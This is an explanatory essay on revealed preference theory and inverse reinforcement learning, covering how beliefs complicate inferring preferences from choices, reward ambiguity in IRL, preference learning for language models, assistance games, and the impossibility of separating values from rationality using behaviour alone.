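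A penalty also implies that participants weigh the rule against the money. Hoeft et al. (2025) contrast this with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that a legal norm simplifies a decision, so that people no longer weigh every reason for and against. A participant who waits because of the rule, without weighing the money, would look the same as one with a very large k.

The biggest reason for doubt about the 19 or 20 per cent is that the experimenters who wrote the rule were also paying the participants, so some people may have waited because they took the rule as an instruction from an employer. In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman says that people act partly from "a sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules". The choices alone don't show this, since a participant could wait every time and still think the rule ridiculous.

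Reasons more familiar to economists had a smaller effect than one might expect. In a further experiment, 55 per cent waited in the basic task, 61 per cent when breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, and 78 per cent when breaking it carried a 90 per cent chance of losing all their money. Watching six others cross on red reduced the share who waited from 77 to 55 per cent. In another experiment, reported in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) also found that seeing violations led to more of them.

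### What a change of menu can tell us about duty

Suppose Nora gives $5 in the original $10 game. Here is what four possible motives would lead her to do on the other menus.

| Nora's motive | If offered $9 to leave unseen | In the private game |
|---|---|---|
| She likes the receiver to have some money | Stays | Gives |
| She thinks she owes him a share | Stays | Gives |
| She dislikes seeming selfish | Leaves | Keeps everything |
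| She thinks it wrong to disappoint people who expect something | Leaves | Keeps everything |

The new menus separate the first two motives from the last two, which the original game could not do. But each pair includes a duty. If Nora leaves, she may be protecting her image or avoiding an obligation that she thinks arises only when someone expects a gift. If she stays, she may be acting from duty or from affection for strangers.

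A different menu can help with the second case. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let some participants avoid finding out how their choice would affect the other person, and these participants behaved fairly less often than those who were told. This is close to Sen's example of the person who could switch off the news about torture. If Nora gives only because she feels bad when someone goes without, she has a reason not to find out, but if she thinks she owes the other person a fair share, she needs to know how her choice would affect him.

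Even this test depends on what Nora thinks she owes. If her principle is only that she must not knowingly leave someone worse off, she can stay ignorant without breaking it. An experimenter can deal with this by specifying one duty in advance, such as giving a stranger half whether or not he will ever know. If Nora then takes the $9, she has not acted on that duty. She may still believe in it, because people sometimes do what they think is wrong.

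## Must beliefs be known before choices reveal preferences?

Experimenters can tell people exactly what each choice will pay. Outside the laboratory, people act on their own beliefs, some of which are false. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo finds Juliet in a tomb, where a drug has made her seem dead. He thinks she is dead and takes poison. He chose death when he could have lived with Juliet, so if preferring means choosing, he preferred death to life with her. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman uses the case to argue that people choose based on both their preferences and their beliefs. Romeo preferred life with Juliet but thought he could no longer have it.

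In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman had already called for economists to abandon the notion of revealed preference. He agreed with its defenders that theories should be testable, but he did not think this required economists to avoid mentioning states of mind.

### Two people with umbrellas

Omar and Petra each carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain times the harm of getting wet exceeds the trouble of carrying it. Omar doubts it will rain, but he is on his way to an interview in his only suit. Petra thinks rain is quite likely but wouldn't much mind getting wet.

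| | Chance of rain, in their view | Harm of getting wet | Expected harm without an umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Petra | 50% | 20 | 10 |

Both of them take an umbrella if carrying it is 5 units of trouble, and both leave it at home if it is 12. An observer who varies only the umbrella's weight will never see them choose differently from each other, because both switch at 10 units. He can infer that the chance of rain multiplied by the harm of getting wet is 10, but a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 1,000 would fit just as well.

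The observer could tell Omar and Petra apart if he knew what they believed. Suppose both accept a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain. Omar's expected harm from getting wet rises to 20 and Petra's falls to 4, so if the trouble of taking an umbrella is 5, only Omar takes one. But if Petra ignores the forecast and still thinks the chance is 50 per cent, she takes hers too. If the observer assumes she believes the forecast, he will conclude that the harm to her of getting wet is more than 25, when it is 20. An algorithm that infers people's goals from their behaviour can make the same mistake about their beliefs.

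Decision theorists also infer beliefs from bets, a method that Leonard Savage axiomatised in 1954. The observer could offer Omar a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if he draws a red ball from an urn, and vary the share of red balls until he doesn't mind which bet he gets. If that happens at 10 per cent, Omar seems to think the chance of rain is 10 per cent. But this assumes that £10 is worth the same to him in any weather. If he would need a taxi in the rain, and £10 were worth three times as much to him then, the same belief would make him indifferent at 25 per cent. To correct for this, the observer has to know something about the preferences he was trying to discover. Beck (2024) argues more generally, in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, that we can derive beliefs from behaviour only if we already know the person's preferences.

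### Can a pattern of choices explain a choice?

Philosophers also object that a pattern in someone's choices cannot cause those choices, since nothing causes itself. Yet economists often say that people's preferences cause their choices.

Some defenders of revealed preference reply that one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. On this account, one choice can cause another. In Beck's example, someone who had not turned on the gas would not have lit the lighter. But Beck denies that this is enough for revealed preferences to explain choices. Suppose Petra chooses coffee over tea, and would also choose a coin toss that might win her coffee over one that might win her tea. To test whether the first choice causes the second, an experimenter would have to change only the first, perhaps by nudging her hand towards the tea. She would still pick the coin toss for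 coffee, because she would still like coffee better. To change both choices, the experimenter would have to change whatever about Petra produces them, which Beck thinks is her preference.

Beck uses "behaviourist" for someone who identifies preferences with patterns of choice. A behaviourist can instead say that a preference links circumstances to choices, so that the choice changes when the circumstances do. Beck accepts that this sometimes works, but only if the circumstances include what people expect. He borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give, and regrets that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret suggests that he would give if he expected others to. Beck doubts that a behaviourist can easily explain why a feeling should be evidence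 about a pattern of choices.

### Gul and Pesendorfer's case for ignoring psychology

The best-known defence of doing without psychology is *The Case for Mindless Economics*, which the Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote in 2005 and published in 2008. They were responding to colleagues who wanted to rebuild economics on findings from psychology and brain research. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, divide their position into three claims:

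- Only people's choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory.
- A theory's content is what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory.
- A theory should describe the choices it predicts as maximising some objective function.

This gives Gul and Pesendorfer an answer to the umbrella example. If Omar's and Petra's numbers lead them to bet differently, economists can tell Omar and Petra apart by their bets. If the numbers never lead to different choices of any kind, there is no difference between the two for an economist.

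It also explains why they think brain research cannot refute economics, which on their view makes no claims about brains. Econlib (2006) calls the underlying point perfectly sensible, and compares it to rejecting the claim that a study of cats has disproved a theorem about prime numbers. According to *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), Gul and Pesendorfer accept that economists commonly draw on psychology for ideas. A finding that people dread losses might inspire a new model of saving, for example, but economists would still have to test the model against what people save.

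Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists see only the traces electrons leave, yet few people doubt that electrons exist. The evidence available to a science also grows, so even if economists once had only choices to study, they have no reason to refuse other evidence now. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that economists already use other evidence, because standard theory has content that no procedure for eliciting choices could reveal. In the simple case of the two cafés, neither friend's choices show which café they would rather meet at.

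Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't try to reduce decisions to events in the brain. But they think one can describe what a person believes and wants without knowing which of that person's neurons are firing.

### Thoma on describing what people think they are choosing

Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes more than Gul and Pesendorfer do. She accepts that an observer needs to know about people's beliefs, but only to describe their options. In one of her examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An observer who records that she chose wasabi will wrongly expect her to do it again, but one who records that she chose what she took to be avocado won't. Similarly, Romeo chose between death and what he took to be life without Juliet, so his choice reveals only that he preferred death to life without her.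 His preference can still be a pattern in his choices, as long as the observer uses his beliefs to describe his options.

Thoma requires these descriptions to be consistent with what the person believes about her actions and their consequences, provided those beliefs are consistent with one another. The descriptions must also include any feature she perceives if her choice would sometimes depend on whether she thought it was present. For the guest who refuses an apple whenever the number in the basket is prime, Thoma's rule would include the fact that the number is prime, but Broome's would exclude it.

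She thinks this behavioural reading lets economists keep their subject separate from psychology, avoid relying on doubtful theories of how people decide, and apply their models to anyone who chooses consistently, however they do it. Beck replies that economists can do all this even if preferences are mental states, as long as they identify a mental state by what it does and leave open how it works.

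Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, answers Thoma with another of Guala's examples. Vincent goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed, so he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli too. On Thoma's account, they have made different choices, because only Vincent thought he could have gone to the other restaurant. Hausman objects that nobody could then tell by watching either man what he had chosen. To find out what Tony believes, an observer has to make assumptions about what Tony wants, and Hausman thinks these will be assumptions about his mind.

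Hausman also argues that past choices alone do not predict new ones. A woman's vote between two candidates helps us predict her vote between two others only if we can infer from it which policies and personalities she favours. He concedes to Guala that committees, animals and robots might have preferences that work quite differently from those of people. His own account, on which a preference is a ranking in someone's mind, then covers only human preferences.

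In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma defends the behavioural reading by arguing that a description that fits people's choices may not fit their thoughts. Beck discusses an example from Thoma's earlier work. A woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants steady nerves for a meeting. To fit both choices with one ranking, an observer has to distinguish coffee on an ordinary day from coffee before a meeting, but the woman may never have ranked anything so specific. Thoma would first find the ranking that fits the woman's choices, and then ask which thoughts and wishes best explain it.

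Beck's main objection is that Thoma's second condition reintroduces motives. The meeting changes the woman's choice because she cares about her nerves. An observer who has found out which features change her choices has also found out what matters to her, whatever he calls it. This is a good objection to Thoma's claim that economists can describe the options without taking a position on motives, but it doesn't prove that a preference is a state of mind. The disagreement matters less for the observer, because Thoma, Hausman and Beck all think he will misread Romeo, Sam and Tony unless he knows what they believed.

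### Asking a language model for its probabilities

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to avoid the problem by asking language models for beliefs and choices separately. They gave the models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. They also asked the models, in a separate task, to diagnose the same patients or defer the decision. A model that diagnoses illness on weak evidence may assign illness a high probability, or it may treat a missed illness as much worse than a false alarm. The cases involved heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The models, all released in 2025, were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

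If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs of the three options are:

- Diagnose illness: (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm
- Diagnose no illness: p × the cost of a missed illness
- Defer: the cost of deferring

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness a loss of 4, and deferring a loss of 0.5. Someone who minimises expected loss will diagnose no illness when the probability of illness, p, is below 12.5 per cent, diagnose illness when p is above 50 per cent, and defer in between.

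The researchers used a logit model, which economists often use to study consumers. In this model, the probability of choosing an option a is proportional to exp(−expected cost of a), so the option with the lowest expected cost is the most likely choice, and mistakes are more common when expected costs are close. The researchers looked for the costs that made the recorded decisions most probable. The size of these costs depends on how much randomness the researchers assume, so only the ratios between costs are meaningful.

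These ratios depend heavily on p. If a model that cannot defer switches to diagnosing illness when p reaches 20 per cent, it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If it was instead acting on a probability of 50 per cent for those patients, it was treating the two errors as equally bad.

Yamin and colleagues then calculated how often each model made the decision with the lowest expected cost, using first the fitted costs and then the costs the model reported when asked. They repeated both calculations after adding each model's own estimate of p to the question.

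| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with its own estimate in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage here, because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. A high score can also mean very little, because a model that always deferred would score 100 per cent if the cost of deferring were set to zero, whatever the model believed. In some of the settings, the models did defer almost every time.

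The method also assumes that the models act on the probabilities they report, an assumption that *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also examines. Yamin and colleagues added random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average, and the fitted ratios typically moved by 2.5 per cent at most. This suggests that random errors have little effect, but it doesn't show what would happen if a model always reported too low a probability. In another test, they predicted each model's decisions from its reported probabilities, then checked whether also knowing which patients were ill improved the predictions. If it did, the model was using information that its reported probability left out.

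Separating beliefs from costs lets the researchers ask whether a bad decision comes from the beliefs or the costs, and predict how much correcting the faulty one would help. When they told the models which costs to use, the predicted improvement correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvement. When they instead told the models the correct probabilities and assumed that the costs would stay the same, the correlation was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they used costs fitted to the new decisions, but they were then no longer predicting those decisions in advance.

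Models changed their decisions even when the probability added to the question was their own estimate. They became more decisive, and the fitted penalty for deferring rose. Neither should have happened if the models had already been acting on the probabilities they reported. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stating a probability changes the preferences a model acts on. Another possibility is that the model had been acting on a different probability until the question included its estimate. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to estimate the probability first and then use it to compare expected values. A researcher who uses such a prompt knows which probability the model is supposed to use, but the prompt may change the model's decision.

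## How do learning algorithms infer a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extends revealed preference to choices made over time. An algorithm observes a person's actions in a series of situations, where each action affects the next situation, and estimates what she is pursuing.

### Clara's evenings

Clara, who most nights starts another episode when she could go to sleep, is a simple example. Each evening she is in one of two states, fresh or tired, and has two possible actions, watching and sleeping. Watching leaves her tired the next day, and sleeping leaves her fresh. Her policy is the rule for what she does in each state. It can be definite, such as always watching, or probabilistic, such as watching on 73 per cent of nights.

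A reward function gives a number to what happens at each step. Suppose an episode is worth 3 to Clara and a tired day costs her 4, so a tired day that ends with an episode scores −1. These numbers describe what she pursues, which may not be what is good for her. Her discount factor, written γ, is 0.5, so tomorrow's reward counts half as much as today's, and the next day's a quarter as much. Her discounted return adds up the rewards with these weights:

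r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If Clara starts fresh and watches every night, her return is 3 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 2, compared with 0 if she always sleeps. With a discount factor of 0.9, always watching would give her −6, so she would do better to sleep.

The value of an action is the return from taking it now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Watching tonight has a value of 2. Sleeping tonight and watching from tomorrow has a value of 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Tonight's choice affects only tonight's pleasure and tomorrow's tiredness, so the gap can be calculated more quickly as 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 in favour of watching, whether she is fresh or tired this evening.

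### Why a reward of zero always fits

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and an algorithm looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the problem by starting with a policy, assuming it is optimal, and looking for the reward function. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the idea to Kalman, who posed a similar problem for control systems in 1964.

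Suppose Clara watches every night, and the observer knows her discount factor. If an episode adds e to her reward and a tired day subtracts c, watching is optimal whenever e is at least 0.5c. The true values, e = 3 and c = 4, meet this condition, but so do e = 100 and c = 4. Setting both to 0 also works, because every policy then has a return of zero and all are equally good. This all-zero reward function would also fit if she slept every night or tossed a coin.

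Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and suggested choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy most widely from the alternatives. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. But if we apply the rule to Clara and limit e and c to numbers between −10 and 10, the gap between watching and sleeping, e − 0.5c, is largest when e is 10 and c is −10, so we would conclude that she loves being tired. The rule selects an answer but gives us no reason to believe it. Researchers still use versions of it. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) recommends maximising the gap between the expert's policy and a poor one, such as acting at random.

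More observations of the same kind do not rule out a reward of zero. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an experimenter who can put the person in a series of different environments. A zero reward still fits after every experiment, because someone with that reward might behave in any way, including as a person with real goals would. Similarly, a constant utility function fits any choices.

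### Better actions are only more likely

Most people sometimes take the worse option, and many IRL algorithms allow for this. In a common behavioural model, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a) = exp(β × value of a) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions.

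This is the logit model that Yamin and colleagues used, with values in place of costs, and β measures how precisely the person chooses. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she takes the best action more reliably. With two actions, the odds of one against the other are exp(β × the gap between their values). If Clara watches on 73 per cent of nights, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, which is close to exp(1), so β times the gap is about 1.

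| Share of nights Clara watches | Gap in value if β = 1 | Gap in value if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 88% | 2 | 1 |
| 95% | 3 | 1.5 |

The observer can now learn from Clara's lapses. If nothing mattered to her, she would watch half the time, so 73 per cent rules out a reward of zero. The model also gives meaning to the size of the gap between two rewards, whereas ordinal utility only ranks the options. But the observer learns only the product of β and the gap, just as he could learn only the product of the chance of rain and the harm of getting wet. A person who is twice as precise but has half the gap would behave in the same way.

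A wrong β does little harm if the aim is to rank Clara's own policies, because it multiplies all her inferred values by the same number. Skalse and Abate prove that, under this model, the inferred reward still ranks every policy correctly. A wrong β matters more when comparing people. Suppose Clara and her flatmate Quentin, when alone, each choose the television option they prefer 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes both have a β of 1 will conclude that they care equally, but if Clara's β is 1 and Quentin's is 2, he cares half as much as she does.

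A Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes today but values each action as though she would make none tomorrow. Skalse and Abate describe a traveller who can take a direct train or a route with several changes, which is slightly faster if she catches every connection. If she knew she was prone to mistakes, she might sensibly take the direct train. A related model, maximum causal entropy, captures some of this caution by assuming that people maximise their return plus a bonus that increases with the randomness of their behaviour. It grew out of 2008 work by Ziebart and colleagues.

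### Learning from comparisons

People can often judge which of two things is better even when they could not produce either. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used such judgements to train machines. Toussaint (2024) describes the method in his lecture slides, *Inverse RL*. The machine acts for a while, then a person compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour and says which clip in each pair she prefers. An algorithm adjusts the reward function to make her answers as probable as possible, the machine practises with the new reward function, and the cycle repeats.

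Developers train language models on judgements of the same kind, with two answers to a question in place of two clips. To turn the judgements into scores, they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Here r is the score that a reward model, usually another neural network, gives an answer. The formula is the noisy-choice model with two options and β set to 1. If people prefer answer A to answer B 73 per cent of the time, A's score is 1 higher than B's. The predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the scores of all the answers to a question doesn't change them.

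A researcher can test the model with comparisons because, unlike Clara's evenings, they can put the same option on several menus. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, each 73 per cent of the time. The model then scores A one point above B and B one point above C, and predicts that people will prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. If they instead prefer C to A 73 per cent of the time, no set of scores fits all three results. With equal numbers of judgements on each pair, the algorithm's best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although the actual split is 73 to 27 each time.

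### Noisy choice and the axioms of economics

Dina's two purchases showed that she was not maximising any utility function. Two choices could never show that Clara isn't Boltzmann-rational, because the model allows any action on any occasion and restricts only how often she takes each one.

Even her long-run frequencies may not refute it. Skalse and Abate point out that every policy that gives each action a positive probability has some reward function that fits it. The reward may depend on the state as well as the action, so no option need appear on more than one menu. Suppose Clara watches 73 per cent of the time when she is fresh and 40 per cent when she is tired. No values of e and c fit both rates, since they make the gap the same in both states. But the observer can always say that an episode is worth less to her when she is tired.

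Once the observer fixes the options in advance, he can test the model. If the values of tea, coffee and water are fixed, the odds of choosing tea over coffee should be the same whether or not water is on the menu. Someone who behaved like Ben, but with some noise, would violate this by usually choosing tea from the full menu and usually choosing coffee when water is removed.

An economist who runs a GARP test learns whether a utility function exists before trying to find one. Most IRL algorithms skip this check and return the best reward function they can find, however badly it fits. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert doubts that the human judgements used to train these models would pass such a test. Expected-utility theory requires preferences to be complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant alternatives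 in a gamble. Lambert thinks essentially none of this holds for human feedback, because people's preferences drift as they label, change with the framing, and involve many qualities that a reward model reduces to one number.

### What stays ambiguous when the model is right

Even if the observer has the right behavioural model, knows β and γ, and has watched Clara long enough to know her policy exactly, he still can't tell her reward function from some others. Here are three that predict the same behaviour now, with the gap between watching and sleeping that each implies if circumstances change.

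| An episode | A tired day | Gap now (γ = 0.5) | Gap if γ were 0.9 | Gap if coffee prevented tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 1 | −0.6 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 4 | 1 | 2.6 | −1 |

In the first row, Clara enjoys the episodes but dislikes being tired the next day. In the second, tiredness doesn't bother her. In the third, the series bores her, but she enjoys being drowsy the next day.

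Skalse and Abate show that two operations account for all the ambiguity that remains under the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models. The first, potential shaping, moves reward from one time to another. The analyst assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. If Φ is −4 for tired and 0 for fresh, each night that leads to a tired day loses 2 and each tired day gains 4, which turns the first row into the second. These additions cancel over time, except for an amount that depends only on Clara's starting state.

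The second operation redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average reward. Because watching always leaves Clara tired, an observer can't tell whether to attribute the 2 that potential shaping subtracted to the episode or to the tiredness it causes. He could assign any reward to watching and waking up fresh, since this never happens.

Neither operation affects how the reward function ranks policies in the same environment, so the observer can use any row to find a policy for a person with Clara's discount factor and Clara's coffee. The rows can give different results when he uses the reward function under other conditions. If γ were 0.9, the first row would favour sleep and the others would not. If the coffee changed, the third row would give a different result from the others.

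The change can be small. An episode worth 101 and a tired day worth −200 also give a gap of 1 when γ is 0.5. At 0.51, the gap is 101 − 102 = −1, and sleeping is better. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor changes at all, reward functions that fit the old behaviour perfectly can disagree about the new situation as much as their measure allows, except where actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true if any of the probabilities linking actions to outcomes change. These results describe the worst case. An analyst may reasonably think that nobody minds a tired day fifty times as much as Clara does, but he can't infer that from her evenings.

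If the observer assumes that people always take the best action, he learns even less. He can recover which policies are optimal in the same environment, but usually not how the other policies rank, so he can't say which of two imperfect evenings Clara would prefer.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a simulation with ten states and five actions in which an algorithm, given one person's complete policy, found a reward function that reproduced the policy closely but was wrong. Seeing the person also act with a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, reduces the ambiguity. In Clara's case, it would be enough to observe her with coffee. If the observer sees that her gap with the coffee is 3, then e must be 3, and since e − 0.5c is 1, c must be 4. This assumes that coffee changes only her tiredness and not what she wants, the kind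 of assumption that was so hard to check in the example of Julia's apples.

### Copying Clara or helping her

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants. A streaming company that needs to know how many people will be watching at midnight can copy Clara's policy and ignore her motives. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, adjusts a policy to make the person's observed actions as probable as possible under that policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 that learned to imitate human drivers.

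IRL can also help a machine perform nearly as well as an expert, even when it gets the reward wrong. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) describe reward as a weighted sum of features, such as episodes and tired days. If Clara starts fresh and watches every night, her discounted total is 2 episodes and 1 tired day, so her return is 2e − c. A machine that produces the same totals gets the same return whatever e and c are. The algorithm starts with some policy and looks for weights under which the expert outperforms every policy tried so far by the widest margin. It then finds the best policy for those weights and repeats. Abbeel and Ng prove that the machine soon performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, though the algorithm may never discover that reward.

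A friend who is thinking of buying Clara better coffee needs to know which row of the table is true. The coffee would be a kindness if it is the first, make no difference if it is the second, and spoil her days if it is the third. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced a Bayesian form of IRL in 2007, distinguished between learning a policy from an expert and learning rewards for their own sake, as when someone wants to find out what a person prefers. Skalse and Abate write mainly about the second aim.

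According to Toussaint, inferring a reward has two advantages over copying. A machine can apply the reward to quite different situations, and it may do better than the person it learned from. Skalse and Abate's theorems show that nobody can guarantee the reward will work in different situations, though it still can if the observer has seen enough of them or already knows something about what people like. To do better than Clara, a machine must treat some of what she does as a mistake, and in the noisy-choice model an assumption determines which actions those are.

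### Machines that are unsure what people want

In the methods described so far, the algorithm only observes the person's actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, instead models learning as a game between the person and the machine. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

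Suppose Clara's television can switch itself off at midnight, stay on or ask her. Its designers think watching is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to her, measured by her own reward, with sleeping worth 0. Switching off is then worth 0, and staying on is worth 0 on average. Asking annoys her, which subtracts 0.2, but it lets the television do whichever is better for her. The television should therefore ask, because asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average.

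Now suppose the designers had first seen Clara watch three nights in a row. With β at 1, the odds that she is better off watching grow by a factor of exp(1) each night, so three nights raise them to about 20 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. Staying on is now worth about 0.9 and asking about 0.75, so the television should stay on without asking. The designers have updated a probability distribution over reward functions, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed. But the designers' conclusion assumes that Clara usually does what she values, and three nights of watching would look the same if she were hooked.

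People also behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. A cook on her own takes the nearest pan, but if she is teaching a robot, she might open every cupboard that she wants it to use. An ordinary IRL algorithm would infer that she likes opening cupboards, whereas a robot in an assistance game can treat her actions as teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best behaviour for a person acting alone is not the best in their game, and that good solutions include active teaching by the person and active learning by the machine.

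### What developers used in 2025 and 2026

A language model fits easily into the framework of states and actions. Sun and van der Schaar treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action. The new state is the old text with the token added, so the effect of each action is certain and only the reward function is missing.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes three ways developers were training models by 2026. They trained models to imitate expert demonstrations, and they learned rewards from people's preferences between answers. Where a program could check the outcome, for instance by running tests on code, they rewarded success directly. Lambert describes preferences as what developers turn to when there is no right answer, such as when they ask which of two poems is better. He reports that almost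 everyone who uses preferences trains on which of two answers people chose, even when those people also recorded how much better it was.

Whether this counts as IRL depends on how broadly one uses the term. Sun and van der Schaar include any method that builds a reward model from human data. Lambert means the original problem, learning a reward from behaviour, and finds it "oddly absent" from the training of language models on human feedback. Wiliński and colleagues try to bring it back. Their method learns to tell expert answers from the model's own by a small set of features, and uses the result as a reward. It improved models whether or not they had already learned to imitate the experts. The idea of finding a reward that separates the expert from everyone else goes back to Ng and Russell.

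People paid to compare answers usually work from detailed instructions. In 2022, OpenAI's labellers had pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. Lambert asks whether such workers follow the instructions or their own values. The formula gives a cautious answer the same score whether a labeller marked it as better because she likes caution or because she was following instructions, even if she thought it timid.

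## Can a learner infer values without assuming how rational people are?

The methods described so far assume something about how people choose, usually that they take better options more often than worse ones. But people also repeat the same mistakes, and nobody has a complete list of them. A learner might therefore try to infer from a person's behaviour both what she wants and how well she pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

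They describe a person by a pair consisting of a reward function and a behavioural model, which they call a planner. The behavioural model takes in any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all her good sense, biases and mistakes. A pair fits her if the model, given the reward function, returns the policy she follows.

They also assume that the learner already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations she has never met, so watching her for longer can't help. An observer with the right behavioural model can reduce the remaining ambiguity by seeing the person in new environments, but that won't work here.

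### Cake at parties, salad at home

Rosa eats cake at parties and salad at home, although she could have either one in either place. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some behavioural model turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a model that returns Rosa's policy whatever reward function it receives. Under this model, she would eat the same meals whether she loved cake, hated it or cared about nothing.

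Three pairs fit Rosa without telling us anything about her. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Behavioural model | Cake at a party | Salad at a party | Cake at home | Salad at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Indifferent: does what Rosa does, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perverse: takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

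The greedy pair restates the revealed-preference definition. It assigns 1 to whatever Rosa chooses and 0 to whatever she rejects, just as we could number the nurse's options after seeing whether she worked on Christmas Day. Rosa therefore never makes a mistake. The perverse pair makes every meal she chooses a mistake, while the indifferent pair gives her no preferences, so none of her choices can be mistakes.

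Most people would explain Rosa's meals differently. She may value salad everywhere but give in to temptation at parties, or she may value cake everywhere but avoid it when she is alone because of an exaggerated fear of gaining weight. Suppose a friend who wants to give her as much reward as possible cooks for her at home and fills her plate at parties.

| Explanation of Rosa's meals | Best food at a party | Best food at home |
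|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Cake | Salad |
| Indifferent | Either | Either |
| Perverse | Salad | Cake |
| Temptation at parties | Salad | Salad |
| Exaggerated fear at home | Cake | Cake |

All five explanations predict the same meals, but every plan the friend could adopt follows from at least one of them. A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, gives a more alarming example. A machine might infer that a man doesn't really want the coffee he drinks every morning, and help him give it up. It might also infer that he really wants heroin, because he would seek it out once he had tried it, and that he is making a mistake by not trying it.

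Opposite rewards can plausibly explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, with a full house. Only four tens would beat her, and Bob is playing as if he had them. Alice calls, perhaps because she wants his money and trusts the odds, which favour her. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and believe from his confident manner that he has the tens. One could distinguish these explanations by watching what she does when she knows his cards, but only by assuming that she is then trying to get what she wants.

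### How much a helper could lose

Suppose the friend serves Rosa one meal at a party and one at home, each with a reward between −1 and 1. Her total reward is between −2 and 2, so her loss compared with the best meals is at most 4. If he serves cake and then salad, and her true reward is −1 for each of these and 1 for the alternatives, she loses the full 4. If he tosses a coin to choose each meal, her expected loss is at most 2. No plan guarantees a smaller expected loss.

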